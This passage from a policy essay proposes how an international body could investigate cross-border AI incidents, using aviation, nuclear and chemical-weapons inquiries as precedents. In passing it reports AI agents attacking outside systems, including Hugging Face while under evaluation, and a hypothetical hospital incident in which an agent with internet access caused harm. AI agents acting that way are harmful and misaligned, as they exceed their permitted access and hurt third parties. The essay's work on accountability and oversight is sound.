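So even an explicit treaty right did not get the inspectors into the building. But it let the Board treat the refusal as a breach within about seven weeks, whereas the Soviet Union had broken no clear duty when it turned ICAO's team away in 1983. An AI treaty could include the same right and require states that leave the treaty to keep cooperating over earlier incidents.

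The IAEA also had measurements from its earlier inspections, which gave it specific reasons to doubt North Korea's account. Routine deposits of log hashes could give AI investigators a similar starting point.

### Requesting and opening an inquiry

Any ICAO member can request an inquiry, even if it has no seat on the Council. This rule helped South Korea and Iran, and an AI body could copy it. But the AI body would also need a way to screen requests. ICAO has ordered only six of these inquiries since 1973, counting both into Flight 007, while AI agents attacked outside systems in several cases in the summer of 2026 alone. Governments might also file requests to pry into each other's companies.

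A reasonable filter would require that an incident caused, or nearly caused, serious harm across a border, and that there is some reason to doubt the national investigator's independence. It should include systems still being tested, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were under evaluation at the time. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

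Allowing only the affected state to request an inquiry would reduce frivolous requests. But a small country might not request one if it depended on the accused government for trade or protection.

There are at least four ways to open an inquiry once someone has asked:

| How it opens | Precedent | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of the governing council votes for it | ICAO | It starts with broad political support | It takes days or weeks, and abstentions can defeat it |
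| It goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it | Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | The accused state can hardly block it | States with secrets may refuse to join |
| The head of the staff decides | IAEA requests for special inspections | It is fast | One official has to withstand the political pressure |
| The affected state invites a team to its own territory | OPCW, since 2018 | It needs no vote | The team gets only the evidence in that state |

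The second method would suit AI best, because delay helps anyone who wants the logs to disappear. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW Executive Council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. If major powers rejected that rule, an ordinary majority vote would be tolerable as long as the head of the staff could request preservation orders before the vote. Under either rule, the affected state should be able to invite a team. Country B would then have investigators in its hospital within days, although they would still lack the developer's logs.

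### Whether an accused state can block it

No state has a veto in ICAO's Council. The Soviet Union voted against the 1983 inquiry and lost. An AI body should go further and bar both the accused state and the requesting state from voting on whether to open an inquiry. Friendly governments could still vote the way either state wanted, but that state would need many more allies than a veto-holder does.

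The Syrian case is a good reason not to give this decision to the UN Security Council. The United States, China and Russia each have a veto there, and agencies that might one day cause an AI incident. Without a veto, however, these states may refuse to join the body.

A budget vote can also block an inquiry, so an AI body should have a reserve that its head can spend without another vote once an inquiry opens.

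### Appointing and paying the team

ICAO's Secretary General can assign existing staff to an inquiry. An AI body would have to find people with rare skills, many of whom have worked for a developer, taken money from its funders or publicly criticised it.

Disputes over neutrality have already started. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some outside evaluators had been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk. The UN panel's members must disclose their interests, and no more than two may share a nationality or employer. Even so, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

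Excluding everyone with such links would leave too few competent investigators. It would be better to exclude only people with a direct interest in the case and publish everyone else's connections. The accused and affected states could object to a named investigator, but an independent person should decide whether the objection is justified.

Developers should not pay for inquiries into their own systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety assessments, which now come from the companies or assessors they choose. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors.

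Compulsory fees from member states would be the safest way to fund international inquiries, though governments pay them reluctantly. A general levy on developers would raise more, but a few large companies would provide most of it and could threaten to stop paying. The UN panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, which is adequate for writing reports but risky for an investigation that might offend a donor.

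### Naming those responsible

ICAO's mandates have not made clear whether investigators may name a culprit. The Ryanair team traced responsibility only as far as an unidentified man, and the Council then blamed senior officials without publishing its reasoning. An AI inquiry should have explicit permission to name responsible organisations and states, and its members should set a standard of proof in advance. "Reasonable grounds to believe", the standard in the Ltamenah case, is lower than a criminal court would require, so the report should also describe the evidence against its findings. The inquiry should give the names of individuals privately to prosecutors.

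Companies and officials will be more guarded with an inquiry if its report may blame them. Most AI incidents involve no suspicion of a government, and a national investigator could handle those without assigning blame, as in Annex 13 investigations. The international inquiry would be for the few cases where the purpose is to determine who was responsible.

Investigators would also have to avoid treating the AI system as the culprit. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the UN panel of shifting blame from OpenAI to its model. This is somewhat unfair, because in its brief, the panel traces the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training, access and controls. But they are right that it is not enough to say that the agent did it. In the hospital case, the report should establish who set the task, who gave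 the agent internet access and who dismissed the warning.

### The draft, and publishing before governments vote

In 1993 ICAO discussed its findings with all four governments before finishing the report on Flight 007. In 2022 it recorded no further questions to Belarus after interviewing the controller, and Belarus complained, with some justification. An AI inquiry should send the same draft to the accused state, the affected state and the companies, and give them perhaps 30 days to correct errors and request redactions. It should publish their replies with the report, but none of them should be able to block publication. The main risks are leaks and pressure on witnesses, so the draft should leave out anything that identifies a witness.

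ICAO's Council decides whether to release a report. An AI inquiry's investigators could instead publish the facts before governments vote on a response. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already works this way. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The aviation cases suggest how the rule would work for an inquiry:

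- **Flight 007, 1983.** Early publication would have given more attention to a navigation error that the flight recorders later ruled out. The press reported that theory anyway, without the investigators' doubts, so publication might have reduced the confusion.
- **Flight 007, 1993.** The Council released the report in the same resolution that avoided endorsing it. If Russia and South Korea had not accepted that compromise, their objections could have delayed the report. Publishing first would have removed that risk, and the Council could still have declined to endorse the conclusions.
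- **Ryanair, 2022.** Readers who already had the final report would have noticed at once that it did not mention senior officials. The Council might then have explained how it reached that conclusion.

Publishing first therefore works fairly well, but a government may hand over less information if it knows that it cannot influence the release. The rule also does not stop governments from condemning someone before there is a report, as the Assembly condemned Israel in 1973. To address that, a second rule could bar the body from voting on blame until the report has been public for a month.

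### Deciding what follows

The ICAO Council orders an inquiry, receives the report and decides whether to condemn a member state. Having all three roles makes it easy for the Council to act, but the wording of its decisions has partly followed alliances. A panel of judges would be fairer but slower, and states would have to accept its authority in advance, which few governments do willingly. The panel would also have little law to apply until states agreed on rules for AI agents.

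For now, the simplest option is to let the inquiry publish its findings and leave penalties to governments and courts. Most of the practical consequences of the Ryanair diversion came from them. The body could still require the accused state to answer the report's recommendations within six months, then publish the reply or state that none was received. It should also keep the evidence for prosecutors. The OPCW's 2018 decision similarly requires its staff to preserve information and give it to a UN mechanism that investigates crimes in Syria.

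### What ICAO already had

ICAO was able to improvise its first inquiry in 1973 because it had existed for decades and governments needed it for other reasons.

| What ICAO had | Nearest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every state as a member | The UN General Assembly | Its members have accepted no duties to help investigate AI incidents |
| A permanent staff | National AI institutes, and nonprofits such as METR | The institutes belong to governments, and the nonprofits need companies' consent |
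| Agreed technical rules | The institutes' guidance on testing, and EU and state laws | No worldwide rules cover what agents may do or what records operators must keep |
| States' need for one another's airspace | Access to chips, cloud computing, models and customers | A few countries control most of the supply |

ICAO's technical rules were useful because they let it compare the Soviet interception with its own standards, and the response in Minsk with its alert procedures. Investigators of an AI incident could establish that an agency had ignored a warning for several minutes, but they would have no agreed rule on how quickly it should have reacted. A short set of rules on logging, human supervision and emergency shutdown would help, even if states agreed on nothing else.

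Airspace is the hardest part of the ICAO model to replace. Almost every country wants its airlines to fly abroad, so almost every country has something to lose by leaving the system. With AI, the United States could cut many countries off from advanced chips and models, and few of them could do the same in return. Their best leverage is access to their markets. The EU, for example, could require developers that sell there to keep logs and answer an inquiry's requests. Some companies might withhold products in response, and the requirement would not apply to an intelligence agency that builds its own system.

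Needing access to other states' airspace did not make the Soviet Union cooperate with the ICAO inquiry in 1983 either. States' need for one another helps keep them in an organisation but does not guarantee that they will hand over evidence.

### Whether the United States and China must agree

An AI inquiry could begin without either country's consent. The General Assembly created the UN panel without a vote in 2025. When the Assembly later moved to appoint the members, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The appointments still went ahead. The Inquirer reported that the American representative said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

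A group of willing states could also start on its own. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, issued a statement asking UN members to consider a new international body for advanced AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the body's possible tasks as setting standards, verifying compliance and convening states when AI passes agreed thresholds. The statement also calls for governments to share reports of serious incidents. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it.

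American and Chinese consent matters much more for evidence. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and only their own governments can reliably force them to preserve logs or admit investigators. If the incident involves a model running on an American company's service, an inquiry without US cooperation may miss the most important records. China's consent would matter less if an operator in another country had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, because the operator would hold the logs.

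Neither government is likely to accept inspections of its intelligence agencies. They might accept a narrower promise to issue preservation orders to companies after any serious cross-border incident, since either could be the victim.

### An ad hoc inquiry or a standing body

An ad hoc inquiry is the more realistic choice in the short term. The General Assembly could create one by a vote, with no new treaty and no veto, as it did in 2016 for the UN mechanism on Syria. The experts could be chosen to suit the incident, and governments would not have to pay staff between incidents. Governments also tend to resist permanent investigators. Augustin records that several states, including Canada and the United States jointly, proposed standing commissions on aviation security between 1971 and 1973, and that none of the proposals gained acceptance.

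He argued against a standing body on the grounds that ICAO had always agreed to investigate when a state asked. But ICAO already had the staff, the membership and the meeting room. An ad hoc AI inquiry would have to create all of these after the incident, when every government would know which rules would help or hurt it. In the hospital case, the companies would have deleted their logs one day after Country B's request, and very few new institutions could hire an investigator in that time.

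A standing body would also get practice on smaller incidents, so its first investigation would not be of a crisis between two major powers. But it could gradually lose its independence through appointments and budgets, while governments cited its existence as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

Permanence mostly helps in the first few days, so the permanent part can be small. A standing office of perhaps a dozen people could receive requests, send preservation requests, hold the log hashes and keep a list of vetted investigators. It would assemble a separate team for each inquiry and dissolve it afterwards. The 21 countries and the European Commission could set up such an office without waiting for the United States or China, although its preservation requests would at first have legal force only in the countries that joined.
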